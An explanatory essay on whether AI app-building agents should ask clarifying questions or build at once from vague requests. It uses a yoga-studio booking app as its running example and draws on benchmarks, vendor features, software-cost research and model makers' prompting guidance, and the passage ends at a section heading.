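# Should AI App-Building Agents Ask Questions Before They Build?

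## What an agent must decide when a request leaves things out

An app-building agent is an AI system that writes, runs and often hosts a whole application from a description in ordinary language. People with no programming experience use commercial examples such as Lovable, Replit, Bolt and v0 in a web browser. The practice is called "vibe coding", a term the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined in February 2025. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) reviews 266 sources and describes the practice as a loop. The user says what they want, a large language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) generates code, and the user runs the result, then uses the next message to report whatever seems wrong. In the strict form of the practice, nobody reads the code line by line, and the user accepts or rejects the application mainly on how it behaves.

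A user's first message can be as short as a sentence. A request is underspecified when it leaves open decisions the user would have a preference about. For each one, the agent can ask the user a clarifying question or make the choice itself. A choice the user never confirms is an unchecked assumption.

### From one sentence to a running application

Suppose the owner of a small yoga studio types, "Build me a simple booking app for my yoga studio." The next steps vary by product but are much the same everywhere. *FullStack-Agent* (2026) gives one such workflow as a set of instructions to an agent. The agent first analyses the request for core features, visual style, platform and explicit constraints. It then makes a plan and shows the user a short summary. Next, it sets up the standard starting files and tries to write the full application at once. Finally, it tests the back end (the server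 logic and the database) and the front end (the pages people see).

During the third step, the agent has to turn a vague request into a specific program. The database table it writes for bookings will either have a column for the price or not. If the room holds twelve mats and a thirteenth person tries to book, the program will do something, even if nobody considered what it should do.

Whether the agent stops to ask before that point depends partly on settings. Lovable says its Build mode handles a task from start to finish. In its Plan mode, the agent inspects the project, often asks clarifying questions and writes a plan, then builds only what the user approves. Replit's agent similarly builds directly when the Plan toggle is off. So the yoga teacher may have to decide whether she wants questions before she knows there is anything to ask about.

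Agents used to stop for questions less often. *From Prompt to Product* (2025) generated applications with Bolt and Replit in September 2025, and both agents asked for input in only a few builds. Bolt offered a choice between two options, and the researchers picked one at random. Replit asked for an API key (a password for an outside service), which has nothing to do with what the user wants. Some benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing AI systems) forbid questions. *VISTA* (2026), in which agents build web applications from design mock-ups, instructs the agent to "pick the most reasonable option silently and proceed" and counts a run that ends on a question as a failure.

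The tools differ a lot in what they choose. In *Comparing the Quality of Code Generated by Vibe Coding Tools*, da Mota and Gama (2026) gave Lovable, v0 and Replit the same prompt for a wildlife-sighting app, three times each, in May 2026. The tools chose different frameworks, and the nine apps ranged from about 5,600 to about 16,800 lines of code. Line counts exaggerate the gap because about 60% of Replit's lines were duplicates. The study compared code quality and did not examine whether the nine apps made the same choices for their users. Its prompt also spelled out functional requirements, while the yoga teacher's sentence has none beyond "booking".

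### Ten open decisions, and four kinds of missing information

Researchers at the data company Scale AI have a sorting scheme that several later experiments borrow. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, looked at how agents failed on 33 office tasks in a simulated company and grouped the missing information into four kinds:

- **Goal:** what to produce, and what counts as finished.
- **Constraint:** the rules, limits and methods that the work must respect.
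- **Input:** which data, files or systems to use, and where they are.
- **Context:** background knowledge, such as jargon, business rules and local custom.

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, use the same four kinds to measure when an answer arrives too late to help. Applied to the yoga studio, the scheme gives something like this:

| Open decision | Kind | What an agent might choose unasked |
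|---|---|---|
| Do clients book for themselves, or does the owner enter bookings? | Goal | Clients book for themselves |
| Does the app serve one studio or many? | Goal | One |
| Does the app take payment? | Goal | No, it only reserves a place |
| What happens when a class is full? | Constraint | The app refuses the booking |
| How late may a client cancel, and at what cost? | Constraint | Any time, free of charge |
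| Who can see the bookings? | Constraint | Anyone with an account |
| Where does the timetable come from? | Input | Made-up sample classes |
| Where does the app store names and bookings? | Input | The tool's default database |
| Do clients buy single classes, passes or whole courses? | Context | Single classes |
| How should the app look? | Context | White space, pale green, a photograph of someone on a mat |

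The boundary between constraints and context is not sharp. Pu and colleagues treat the colour of a spreadsheet header as a constraint because their task demanded one exact shade. The right look for a yoga studio is context, because choosing it depends on knowing the studio and its clients.

How visible a failure is depends on the kind of gap. *AM-Bench* (2026) sorts gaps into goal, context and constraint, and makes each piece of information either ambiguous or absent. When the goal was absent, 80.0% of runs ended with the task incomplete and no rule broken. Agents completed more of the work when the gap was in a constraint, but the share of runs that complied with the rules fell to 46.6% when the constraint was ambiguous and to 4.7% when it was absent. These were general agent tasks, not app building. If the pattern carries over, an agent that doesn't know what the yoga teacher wants is likely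 to get visibly stuck, while one that has no privacy rule could deliver a working app in which every client can read every other client's name.

A vague word can also do more harm than a missing detail. Pu and colleagues tested this on about 230 versions of their office tasks. When they deleted a detail outright, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded at least once in three attempts on 29.6% of the tasks. When they replaced the detail with a vague phrase such as "the file", the figure fell to 19.2%. Their explanation is that an agent may notice a missing detail, whereas a vague phrase encourages a confident wrong guess. The yoga teacher's word "simple" is similarly vague, since it could mean few screens, no payments, or no client accounts.

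### How a vague prompt becomes a layout and a colour scheme

The last row of the table is the easiest to observe in practice. In *Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) traced the path from prompt to published website. They read 63 sources, 13 of them academic, and the lead author spent a week building sites with six tools. The model makes assumptions to turn the prompt's general mood into a particular layout, colour palette and text. Some tools showed a plan before or after generating the site. Only Replit's tool asked the user for a more detailed specification, and only when the prompt was too short.

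Shin and colleagues' main example is a landing page for a Japanese retail chain. The models produced a minimalist page with a lot of white space and a justification that cited Japanese cultural preference, although web design in Japan tends to be dense with information. Shin and colleagues also imagine a café in São Paulo that ends up with the muted tones and sans-serif type of a fashionable coffee shop anywhere in the world. They propose that the tool show the owner contrasting mood boards before it writes any code.

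Shin and colleagues argue that owners accept the default because the page looks professional, they lack the technical confidence to argue with it, and pushing the model towards something else takes effort. They call this the "good enough" trap. Their method (reading, trying tools, analysing risks) can establish that this happens but not how often, because they did not measure a large sample of sites. Such a default may not always be a mistake, since if the yoga teacher gets pale green and likes it, the agent has saved her a decision.

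### What the user could answer if the agent asked

Whether a question would help depends on what is in the user's head, and there are three quite different possibilities.

The user may have already settled the matter without mentioning it. The yoga teacher lets people cancel up to twelve hours before class, and has posted that rule on her door. The agent can learn the rule by asking her one question.

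A request may also leave something out because the user never considered it. If the agent asks her in the abstract who should be able to see bookings, she may have no answer, or she may say "everyone" when she means that everyone should see the timetable. But she will have an opinion as soon as she sees a page that lists all her clients by name.

The user has no preference about some decisions, such as which database the app uses, and won't form one later. The agent can make any sensible choice that is consistent with what she does care about.

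An agent can learn a preference by asking for it only if the preference is already settled. *ACCORD* (2026), a benchmark of shopping and travel tasks, gives its simulated users (language models that play the user) several kinds of preference. Some are fixed but unstated, and a direct question brings them out. Others are "triggered", as when a shopper wants carbon-fibre plates in running shoes only after learning that they exist. A direct question can't elicit these, so the agent has to bring up the relevant option. Others are flexible, and an agent that misses one still earns partial credit. By *ACCORD*'s own comparison, six earlier benchmarks, two of them about programming, contain no triggered preferences.

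There is some evidence that real people are like this. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater they were to imagine buying. Participants could answer, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. None of them answered all ten questions immediately. They stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation. Apart from gender, no feature got the same type of response from everybody, so an agent cannot tell from the topic alone whether a question will work. A teacher who opens next month, for example, may not yet have the cancellation policy that a teacher with ten years' experience has. The study is small, and sweaters are simpler than software. It also counted any written answer as a preference, and some people may have written something just to finish.

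Showing users options also influences what they want. *DiscoverLLM* (2026) models users who start with a general direction that becomes concrete only when the assistant suggests possibilities. The paper acknowledges that real users may start with no direction at all, in which case the assistant has more influence over what they come to want. A mood board with three styles helps the yoga teacher find out what she likes, but it also makes her less likely to choose a fourth.

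An agent can therefore err in two directions. Under-clarification means building on unchecked assumptions that a worthwhile question would have corrected, such as producing an app that shows client names to strangers. Over-asking means asking questions whose answers would not change the result enough to justify the user's effort, such as quizzing a yoga teacher about databases. Whether a question is worthwhile depends on its value, which is the expected gain from knowing the answer before acting, minus the drawbacks of asking. Pu and colleagues list three drawbacks: the interruption, the delay while work waits for a reply, and the trust an agent loses by asking too much.

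### How researchers test agents on vague requests

Most experiments on this subject share one design. Researchers start with a specification, a written account of what the application must do, which several benchmarks call a product requirements document (PRD). They remove details from it to make a vague request and give the agent only that request. A simulated user who has the full specification answers the agent's questions or reacts to what it builds. The researchers then test the software against the specification and report the pass rate, the share of tests it passes. For the yoga studio, one test might check that a waiting list appears when someone tries to book a full class.

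*ICAE-Bench* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the question-and-answer form. The researchers took 480 tasks from real open-source projects in 12 programming languages, keeping only projects whose own tests ran successfully. They wrote a full specification of each task from the software's actual behaviour, then rewrote it at three levels of vagueness. The agent may ask a limited number of questions, and the simulated user can reply only with facts that the researchers prepared, so it cannot invent requirements. The tests cover what the software does, not how the agent organised the code. Because the target is the same at every level, differences in pass rate reflect how much the agent knew at the start and what it found out.

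The other form relies on feedback. In Wang, Sun and colleagues' *Asuka-Bench* (2026), the agent gets a request for something like a shopping website with a product list, a cart and a user system. The hidden specification adds that customers can sort by price, that products load in a "waterfall" display, and that customers can't order out-of-stock items. Once the agent has built the site, a second AI system clicks through it in a browser to run the tests, and a language model turns the failures into ordinary complaints. The benchmark has 50 such websites and allows three rounds of building and feedback.

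*InteractWeb-Bench* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent choose at each step whether to ask, build, check the site or submit it. Its four types of simulated user are one who rambles, one who speaks in moods and metaphors, one who contradicts themselves, and a minimalist who leaves out colours and layout. The yoga teacher is clearly a minimalist. To stop the agent from just requesting the whole specification, the simulated user looks up and shares only the detail the agent asks about.

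Not every missing detail matters, so Pu and colleagues have a language model score each one before removal. It rates how much damage a wrong value would do and how easily an agent could guess the right one, each as 0, 0.5 or 1, and combines the two:

priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

The yoga teacher's twelve-hour rule might score 1 × (1 − 0) = 1, since the wrong deadline spoils the app for her and nobody could guess the right one. A detail with only cosmetic consequences scores 0. The researchers then run the agent several times without the detail. The gap is "outcome-critical" if the agent fails every time, "divergent" if the results vary, and "benign" if the agent reliably fills in the detail correctly.

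Simulated users make this testing cheap and repeatable, but they are easier to deal with than people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users behaved more alike, cooperated more, gave more information up front and objected less often when things went wrong. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate on retail customer-service tasks varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model simulated the user.

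The hidden specification also settles every decision that a real owner might have left open. A simulated yoga teacher always knows who should see the bookings, so asking her gets more information than asking a real teacher might. The tests can mark an agent down for missing details that a real owner would never have cared about, like the "waterfall" display in the shopping site. Both effects probably make asking look more useful in these experiments than it would be at a real studio.

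## The case for asking before building

Before anyone writes code in an ordinary software company, a product manager works out with the client what the software has to do to meet a business need and how they will know that it succeeded. Engineers then read the specification and point out what won't work. People who want app-building agents to ask first think that the client and the company make most of the important choices during these discussions, so an agent that starts coding straight away makes those choices alone.

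### Cheap code and expensive decisions

Hao Wang and colleagues at the software companies Red Hat and IBM describe software as "a set of decisions" in a blog post, *The Next Bottleneck for Coding Agents Isn’t Code* (2026). They argue that coding agents have made those decisions easier to carry out but not much easier to make. Someone who once needed an engineer to write the code may now need one to work out what the code should do.

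*Turning Intent into Specifications*, a paper by Wang, Han and colleagues, gives the example of a user who asks for a data storage platform. She might expect encrypted files on her own computer if she cares about privacy, or files that sync through the cloud if she cares about convenience. An agent can build either one competently, but if it guesses wrong, she gets a well-made product that isn't what she wanted.

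A longer request does not necessarily solve this. Another example in the paper is a detailed proposal for a tool that checks machine-learning models for bias. It covers interactive charts, continuous monitoring and automatic fixes, but does not specify which definition of fairness the tool should use by default. Some of the standard definitions conflict, so the choice matters. Wang and colleagues have a checklist of 80 such design questions for each of their 50 sample projects.

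The argument applies most strongly to people who can't program, because they don't know which decisions exist. The blog post lists what a good engineer would ask first: what the core workflow is, what the privacy, security and reliability constraints are, what should happen when something fails, and how to tell whether the product is successful. The yoga teacher could answer most of these questions about her studio, but she is unlikely to raise them herself, because nothing in her work has taught her that someone has to decide what an app does when a payment fails halfway.

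*AI for software engineering* (2025) points out that clients have always handed over incomplete and slightly incorrect requirements and relied on programmers to apply common sense. It adds that if an AI system generates the code directly from the requirements, "good-enough requirements may no longer be good enough".

The blog post cites a July 2025 survey of 791 professional developers by the cloud company Fastly. Among senior developers, 32% said that AI had generated more than half of the code they shipped, compared with 13% of juniors. Seniors were also more likely to say that AI helped them ship faster (59% compared with 49%). Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the tools amplify a person's ability to specify, evaluate and steer. That may be right, but seniors could also be better at repairing bad code, and the survey didn't include people who aren't professional developers.

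*Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su, 2026) reports a study in which 100 university students in Zurich made small web applications by prompting alone, without seeing the code. A grader scored the results blind. The quality of the apps correlated with scores on a computer science test at 0.39 and with scores on an essay at 0.29 (0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one). After the researchers controlled for general reasoning ability, the correlation for computer science was still 0.28, while the one for writing fell to 0.19 and was no longer statistically significant. More frequent users of language models did slightly worse.

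The students couldn't have benefited from reading the code, so if their knowledge helped, it must have helped in some other way. Thorgeirsson and colleagues suggest that computer science may teach people to break a problem into parts, though they stress that a correlation can't establish this. They gave the students sample applications to explore, so the study mostly measured how well people describe something they have already seen. All the students had also taken an introductory computer science course. The gap could well be larger for a beginner who has to imagine the whole app.

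Not every question helps, however. Participants in *Vibe Coding for Visualization Implementation* (2026) who wanted unusual charts did not know how to put their requirements into words, and an open question probably would not have helped them. Wang and colleagues give the example of a user who is asked about "CI/CD pipeline integration" (automatic testing and release of code) and replies, "I don't think I use any of those things." They conclude that an agent has to guide people as well as question them. In their tests, agents that asked more questions did not reliably write better specifications.

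### Products that stop to ask

Some companies have built this view into their products. Netlify, a web-hosting company, sells Agent Runners, a service in which an AI agent builds a site or application and puts a preview of it online. On August 19, 2026, Netlify announced that the agent could pause to ask questions before building (*Agent Runners can now ask clarifying questions*, 2026).

Netlify gives the example prompt "Build a tracker dashboard." Previously, the agent had to guess what the dashboard should track and whether its entries should be editable and saved to a database or just read-only placeholders in the code. It also had to choose between a dark, high-contrast design and a light, "editorial" one. Now it can ask the user, who can answer some questions and skip others, skip them all and let the agent decide, or add an explanation in their own words.

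According to Netlify's *Make changes with Agent Runners*, the agent does not ask every time but can pause, usually early in the run, when a prompt leaves open a decision that would change the result. The run then waits indefinitely for an answer and uses no credits (the units Netlify charges for) while it waits. Waiting has small drawbacks. Netlify's *Troubleshoot Agent Runners* advises users whose run looks stalled to check whether the agent has asked a question. The free plan also allows only one active run at a time, so an unanswered question probably delays the next job.

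Other app builders have similar features. Retool's *Agent-generated questions to clarify user intent* describes an agent that asks multiple-choice or open-ended questions in the app builder's chat panel. Hercules' *Answer the Agent's Questions* describes one that pauses mid-run and shows answer buttons. Runable makes the strongest promise, saying in *How the agent works* that asking first means the output matches what the user meant "on the first try".

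Runable's example is a booking site for a fitness studio. The agent asks whether the owner needs online payment for memberships, whether the schedule should come from a database, and whether she wants a map. The first two are among the yoga teacher's ten open decisions. But the agent doesn't ask what happens when a class is full, how late a client may cancel, or who can see the bookings. Netlify's example doesn't include such questions either. Both examples are only illustrations, and the real agents may ask more. Still, wrong guesses about rules and limits are the hardest to see, and an engineer following Wang and colleagues' list would have asked about privacy near the start.

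The companies publish no figures with these features on how often their agents ask questions, how many users answer or skip them, or how many corrections the answers prevent. Netlify's *New clarifying questions in Agent Runners* (2026) says that "in our testing" a few quick answers can make the first build substantially sharper and save time and credits, but it doesn't describe the tests or quantify the savings.

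### Does a mistake cost more the later someone finds it?

Netlify's claim about saving credits is a new version of an old argument in software engineering, that a question at the start saves more work than it takes. If a client and a programmer misunderstand each other, they can fix the problem early by changing one sentence in the specification. Once programmers have built on that sentence, the same fix can mean changing hundreds of lines of code, dozens of tests and many pages of documentation.

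The usual source for the claim that late fixes cost more is Barry Boehm's 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*. Boehm combined data on large systems of the late 1970s from IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs, and plotted a curve for the larger projects in which the cost of a fix rose about a hundredfold before delivery. His data on small projects gave a flatter curve. In *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* (2001), Boehm and Basili wrote that fixing a problem after delivery is "often 100 times" more expensive than fixing it during requirements and design, but they put the ratio at about 5 to 1 for small, noncritical systems. A booking app for one yoga studio is surely closer to those small systems.

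In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) looked for the evidence and traced nearly every citation to Boehm's book or related work. For example, one widely copied kind of table listed nine sets of figures as "studies", but only Boehm's came from real data on multiple projects, and four of the others were made-up examples. Menzies and colleagues also found some later reports of steep increases, and nearly as many of small increases or none. In most cases, they could no longer get the underlying data.

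They then tested the claim on 171 commercial projects from 2006 to 2014. The developers had logged their working time in minutes and recorded the phase in which each defect arose and the phase in which they removed it. To estimate the time per fix, the researchers divided the time spent on a review or test by the number of defects it removed. The table compares their results for requirements errors with the ratios that a later paper took from Boehm's book.

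| When the team fixed the requirements error | Relative cost, from Boehm (1981) | Median minutes per fix, from Menzies and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 1 | 12–13 |
| Design | 5 | 9–10 |
| Coding | 10 | 13 |
| Testing | 50 | 10–33, depending on the type of test |

None of the differences in the last column was statistically significant. The only significant increase in the data was threefold, for errors that arose in planning and lasted until the first tests of individual components. Menzies and colleagues suggest five possible explanations. The effect may be a relic of the punch-card era, it may come and go, or it may occur only in very large systems. Modern working methods or modern tools may also have reduced it.

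Their result is strong evidence against a fiftyfold increase, but it does not rule out a moderate one. Fix times varied a lot, and the median fix times in the later tests were about twice those in the requirements phase, or a little more. The records also stop before delivery, when clients start relying on the software. All 171 teams used the Team Software Process, a management method that emphasises early review, and removed 44% of their defects before coding. These teams had already done much of the checking that Boehm recommended, so their flat curve is a weak argument for skipping it.

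### When an agent can rewrite the code in minutes

The old explanation for the curve was that people had to change everything that depended on the mistake. An agent can now do most of that work. If Menzies and colleagues are right that better tools had already flattened the curve by 2014, agents should flatten it further. Even if Boehm's ratio of 5 to 1 still holds for small systems, a fix that takes a few minutes early on would still not take long later. Mountain Goat Software's *The Cost of Change Curve Is Outdated* concludes that requirements no longer need to be perfect, as long as they can be revised.

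Even when code is easy to produce, some mistakes are hard to correct. Jiang, Cheng and colleagues examined 3,553 real sessions with coding agents and found in *The 2× Rework Tax* (2026) that rework after a late requirement took about twice as much effort as comparable edits. Some mistakes also have consequences outside the code. If the yoga teacher's app has already shown her clients each other's names, fixing the app won't undo the disclosure. The agent also can't correct a mistake until somebody notices it.

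*Shift-Up*, a small comparison by Lipsanen, Kalliokoski and colleagues (2026), gives some idea of how much of that noticing falls on the user. Three of the researchers each built a web application for an online snack bar, with agents writing all the code. The first used Lovable with almost no preparation and stopped at a prototype. The second interviewed the client briefly, made a plan and then prompted the agent feature by feature. The third held a longer interview, used an AI assistant to draw out more requirements, and then had it check the written specification for vague or contradictory terms. This work produced 68 descriptions of what users wanted and 175 automatic tests, and the agent had to pass the relevant tests before moving on.

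The researcher who worked feature by feature used 52% of the prompts to deal with problems found by hand. With the detailed requirements of the third approach, only 9% of the prompts did this, and 62% just told the agent to continue to the next step. The third approach took more work up front and was slower. Lipsanen and colleagues had not finished that version when they reported, and they had not yet compared the quality of the code. Only one person used each approach, so the difference could also come from the person. The automatic tests probably account for part of the difference, since they let the agent find failures that the other researcher had to find by clicking around.

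*When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (Weber, Zimmermann and Franceschetti, 2026) describes a project that supports both sides of the argument. Weber, a professor with a background in software engineering, built an exam-grading application in three working days without writing any code by hand. For the student report, she had specified checkboxes for each grading criterion. The agent built them correctly, but students turned out to need readable feedback. Each new version took only minutes. For a need like this, which she recognised only when she saw the result, building something and reacting to it was quicker than specifying it in advance.

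Other requirements were clear from the start. On the first day, Weber wrote that the application must never accept an AI-suggested grade without the teacher's explicit approval, and the agent turned this rule into automatic tests. Weber and colleagues recommend settling such "knowable" requirements early and discovering the rest by using the software. The yoga teacher's cancellation deadline is knowable in this sense.

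In the project's most severe defect, edits to one exam appeared in another because the code relied on a hidden assumption about how it identified exam questions. Several hundred tests passed without revealing the defect, and it was found only when a person used the app. Weber was the developer, the user and the expert on grading, so she was about as well placed as anyone to notice it. A yoga teacher would have a much harder time finding such a defect in her own booking app.

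## The case for building at once and correcting afterwards

Even if the yoga teacher never finds a defect as deep as the one in Weber's grading application, she will see immediately that her booking page opens on the wrong week, or that the class list is too long to read on a phone. She probably couldn't have mentioned either problem beforehand. People who want agents to build at once point to cases like these. Many users discover what they want by trying something that works, and an agent can give them something to try in minutes.

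### A first version as a question

Thariq Shihipar, who works at the AI company Anthropic, calls such preferences "unknown knowns". They are so obvious to a person that she would never write them down, but she would recognise them on sight. In Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (July 6, 2026), he suggests asking the agent for one page with four very different designs, or for a mock-up with fake data, and then reacting to what it produces. He is an expert describing his own habits, but the sweater shoppers in Saracay and colleagues' study behaved similarly. They could often state a preference only after seeing examples.

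Mathiassen, Seewaldt and Stage (1995), in *Prototyping and Specifying*, offer a theory of why this works. They distinguish complexity, which is how much relevant information developers have to handle, from uncertainty, which is whether that information is available and reliable. A specification helps with complexity by simplifying what people already know, but it can't supply missing information. Trying out a prototype (an early working version) produces new information. They add that each prototype also brings new complexity, so analysis is still needed.

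A first version also covers more decisions than a form. When the agent builds the booking app, it proposes an answer to each of the yoga teacher's ten open decisions. She can object to the two or three she dislikes and ignore the rest. A form with ten questions would make her think about the database too, and it would leave out any decision the agent hadn't thought of.

Suppose a user takes half a minute to answer each question, so ten questions take five minutes. If the agent would have guessed seven of the answers correctly, and she can correct each of the other three with a one-minute message, building at once takes her three minutes. These numbers are invented, and the three-minute total is right only if she notices all three mistakes.

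Questions also delay people who came for speed. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2025) reviewed 101 blog posts, articles and other practitioner sources, and found that speed and accessibility were the main motives for vibe coding. Someone who expects an app and gets a list of questions may leave, though the review didn't measure how often this happens.

### The 1984 experiment

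Barry Boehm's cost curve is the usual argument for settling requirements early, but he also led the classic experiment in favour of building first. In 1982, seven teams of graduate students at the University of California, Los Angeles, spent ten weeks writing the same program (Boehm, Gray and Seewaldt, 1984, *Prototyping Versus Specifying*). It was an interactive version of COCOMO, Boehm's model for estimating the time and effort a software project will take. Users would describe each part of a project by its size and 16 other attributes, such as the skill of the staff.

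Four teams specified first. Kwan and Berry, in *Specify First or Build First?*, a survey of research on the question, explain that these teams presented a requirements document in week 3 and a design document in week 6. The other three teams wrote neither document but had to demonstrate a prototype in week 5. The course leaders gave all the teams feedback along the way. At the end, the researchers scored each program from 0 to 10 on four qualities. Seewaldt later published these averages with Mathiassen and Stage:

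| Average per team | Prototyping (3 teams) | Specifying (4 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 2,064 | 3,391 |
| Hours of work | 325 | 584 |
| Ease of use | 4.67 | 3.25 |
| Ease of learning | 4.89 | 3.71 |
| Functionality | 4.78 | 6.08 |
| Robustness | 3.89 | 5.13 |

The prototyping teams wrote about 40% less code with about 45% less effort. Both groups produced about six lines of code per hour, so the prototyping teams saved time by building less rather than by working faster. According to Kwan and Berry, a specifying team would welcome a new feature as just another sentence in the document, while a prototyping team would promise to add it if there was time.

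Boehm and colleagues call the two sets of programs roughly equivalent in performance, and the four scores add up to almost the same total (18.17 for specifying and 18.23 for prototyping). The prototyped programs were easier to use and learn, but the specified ones did more and were more robust, with better protection against crashes and lost data. Specifying also led to more coherent designs and to software that was easier to integrate. Most students said they would rather maintain a prototyped program, even though they thought the specified ones were more robust and better designed.

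Seven student teams are too few to settle much, and the two groups differed in more than their method. Members of the prototyping teams averaged 53 months of programming experience, compared with 36 for the specifying teams. The prototyping teams were also smaller, and the difference in effort falls from 45% to about a third if we compare hours per person, using the team sizes that Kwan and Berry give. The researchers had supervised the course, so they presumably knew which method had produced each program they scored. The task also suited prototyping, because about 70% of the code was user interface and the calculations came directly from Boehm's book.

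Not all the savings would carry over to an app-building agent. The prototyping teams skipped two documents that an agent can now write very quickly, although the user would still have to read them. The teams also left out features they found hard to build, which an agent has less reason to do. The advantage in ease of use seems more likely to carry over, since it probably came from people reacting to a working screen.

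Later research on commercial software mostly supports early prototypes. Kwan and Berry describe a survey by MacCormack, Verganti and Iansiti of 29 products from 17 internet software companies. A panel of 14 industry observers tended to rate products higher if they got market feedback earlier or if their developers put more effort into the architecture. In a second survey, which covered 29 projects, teams that made early prototypes were more productive and their customers reported fewer defects, a more favorable result for prototyping than the 1984 robustness scores. Both surveys relied on questionnaires that the companies filled in themselves.

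Boehm and colleagues recommended combining specifications with prototypes for most large projects and many small ones. Mathiassen and colleagues tried this at Aalborg University in 1990 with two teams, five students in all, who built the same program. Their programs averaged 7.84 for robustness and 7.00 for ease of use, well above either group in 1982. But the students had better computers and fewer other courses, and they spent an average of 743 hours per team, so Mathiassen and colleagues warn against comparing the scores directly.

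Berry and Wing (1984), in *Specifying and Prototyping*, suggest that starting with a document and starting with a prototype both work because the final program is then the team's second careful pass through the problem. If they are right, building at once is reasonable as long as someone treats the result as a first pass. A yoga teacher who accepts the first app because it looks finished misses the second pass.

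### What model makers tell agents to do

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, publish advice for developers who build products on their models. Much of it favours proceeding without asking.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 for Coding*, a tip sheet from August 2025, includes a sample instruction for the agent to choose the most reasonable assumption and document it for the user rather than ask for clarification, because "you can always adjust later". OpenAI's longer guide to the same model, as described in The Decoder's *Prompting GPT-5 for agentic workflows and advanced coding applications* (2025), recommends that the agent ask more readily when an action involves a payment or a deletion.

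OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide*, from spring 2026, has a template that tells the assistant to "prefer making progress over stopping for clarification" if the request is clear enough to attempt. In the version that the blog gu-log (2026) reproduced on April 30, the assistant should ask if the missing information "would materially change the answer". That exception could be large, since for the booking app it might cover payments, cancellations and privacy.

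The advice for OpenAI's newest models puts more weight on whether the agent can undo its choice. *Using GPT-6.2*, which accompanies models released in November 2026, includes a sample prompt that tells the agent to "Make reasonable, reversible assumptions" and state them. The agent should stop if the scope changes significantly, if it can't continue, if the user needs to make a decision, or before it does anything destructive or irreversible. OpenAI notes that GPT-6.2 Astra, the more powerful of the two models, sometimes proposes a next step and waits for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear, so the advice is partly meant to correct that habit. Developers can also add a tool that lets the model ask a question and continue with any work that doesn't depend on the answer, which would remove much of the delay that makes questions unattractive.

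Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* (June 2026) gives similar advice. For agents that run unattended, it suggests the instruction "For reversible actions that follow from the original request, proceed without asking." The user can't reply during such a run, so a question would block the work. The agent should still stop for "input only the user can provide".

The same guide recommends giving the model a hard task and having it ask clarifying questions before it starts. Shihipar's article from July combines the two approaches. After looking at prototypes, he has the agent interview him one question at a time, starting with those whose answers "would change the architecture". He warns that a small change to the specification can lead to very different code, and that an agent may have trouble undoing its earlier work.

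Neither the GPT-6.2 guide nor the Fable 5 guide includes figures on whether users get better software when agents follow this advice. Their rule about reversible choices also doesn't account for consequences that can't be reversed. For example, an agent would probably decide who sees the bookings without asking, because it can change that later by editing a few lines of code. But if the wrong people have already seen them, the edit can't undo that.

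### Assumptions that a prototype doesn't show

The main objection to building first is that people can react only to what they see. When the yoga teacher opens her app, she sees a list of clients with their names and bookings, as the owner should. She would have to log in as a client to discover that every client can see the same list. She also can't see that the app deletes a booking when someone cancels it, which will matter in six months when she wants to know who keeps cancelling late. And she won't find out how the app handles a failed card payment until one happens. She could send 20 messages about the layout without questioning any of these assumptions the agent made.

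The experiments fit this objection fairly well. In the 1982 experiment, prototyped programs were easier to use, which people can judge from the screen, but scored lower on protection against crashes and lost data. In the *Asuka-Bench* tests, three rounds of feedback on a vague request beat a single attempt at the full specification, but Wang and colleagues found that the remaining failures were mostly in logic and robustness.

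Supporters of building first can reply that looking at the screen is only one way to find a mistake. The agent can run tests in which a payment fails or a thirteenth person tries to book when there are only twelve places. Real clients will run into the same situations within weeks, and some will complain.

This reply works well for things that would be mistakes in any yoga studio, such as charging a client twice, but less well for preferences. If the agent assumes that clients may see each other's names, it may write a test for that, and the test will pass. Fawzy and colleagues found that vibe coders often skipped testing, accepted the code unchanged or handed the checking back to the AI. Real clients do expose some wrong assumptions, but only after they run into the problem, and a client who can see other people's names may never mention it.

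OpenAI's advice that agents state their assumptions is a better answer. If the agent finishes with the line "Clients can see who else has booked", the yoga teacher can object to something she would never have found by clicking around. Such a line is in effect a question with a default answer, asked after the build, and it helps only if she reads it. If the agent lists 40 assumptions, most of them about databases, she will probably miss the important one.

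### Measurements that would decide between the two views

In a good experiment, researchers would recruit owners with real projects, randomly give each one an agent that either asks first or builds first, and follow both groups for some weeks after their apps went into use.

Researchers could test the claim that people learn what they want by seeing it. One group of app owners would answer the agent's questions before the build and again after using the app. If their answers often changed, asking early would be less useful than its supporters believe. If their answers rarely changed, the agent could have saved them a round of corrections by asking first.

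The researchers should also count how many rounds each wrong assumption stays in the app, with separate figures for things the owner can see and for data, permissions and failures. They would have to inspect the apps, because counting complaints would miss mistakes nobody noticed.

To compare speed fairly, researchers should measure the owner's time, including the time she spends finding and describing mistakes. They should also count people who leave when they see the questions and those who leave after a disappointing first version. Building first could easily take less time and still leave more apps with the wrong privacy rule. The researchers would then need to record how those mistakes affected clients before anyone fixed them.

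## The case for asking only what matters

Asking first and building first each apply one policy to the whole request, but the yoga teacher's ten open decisions differ widely. She can say in seconds whether she runs one studio or several, and a wrong guess would affect the whole database. She may not care what colour the buttons are, and the agent can change them in a moment. A third view is that the agent should treat each decision separately. It can ask, infer the answer from what it can already see, or choose a default and tell her what it chose.

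### When a question repays the user's time

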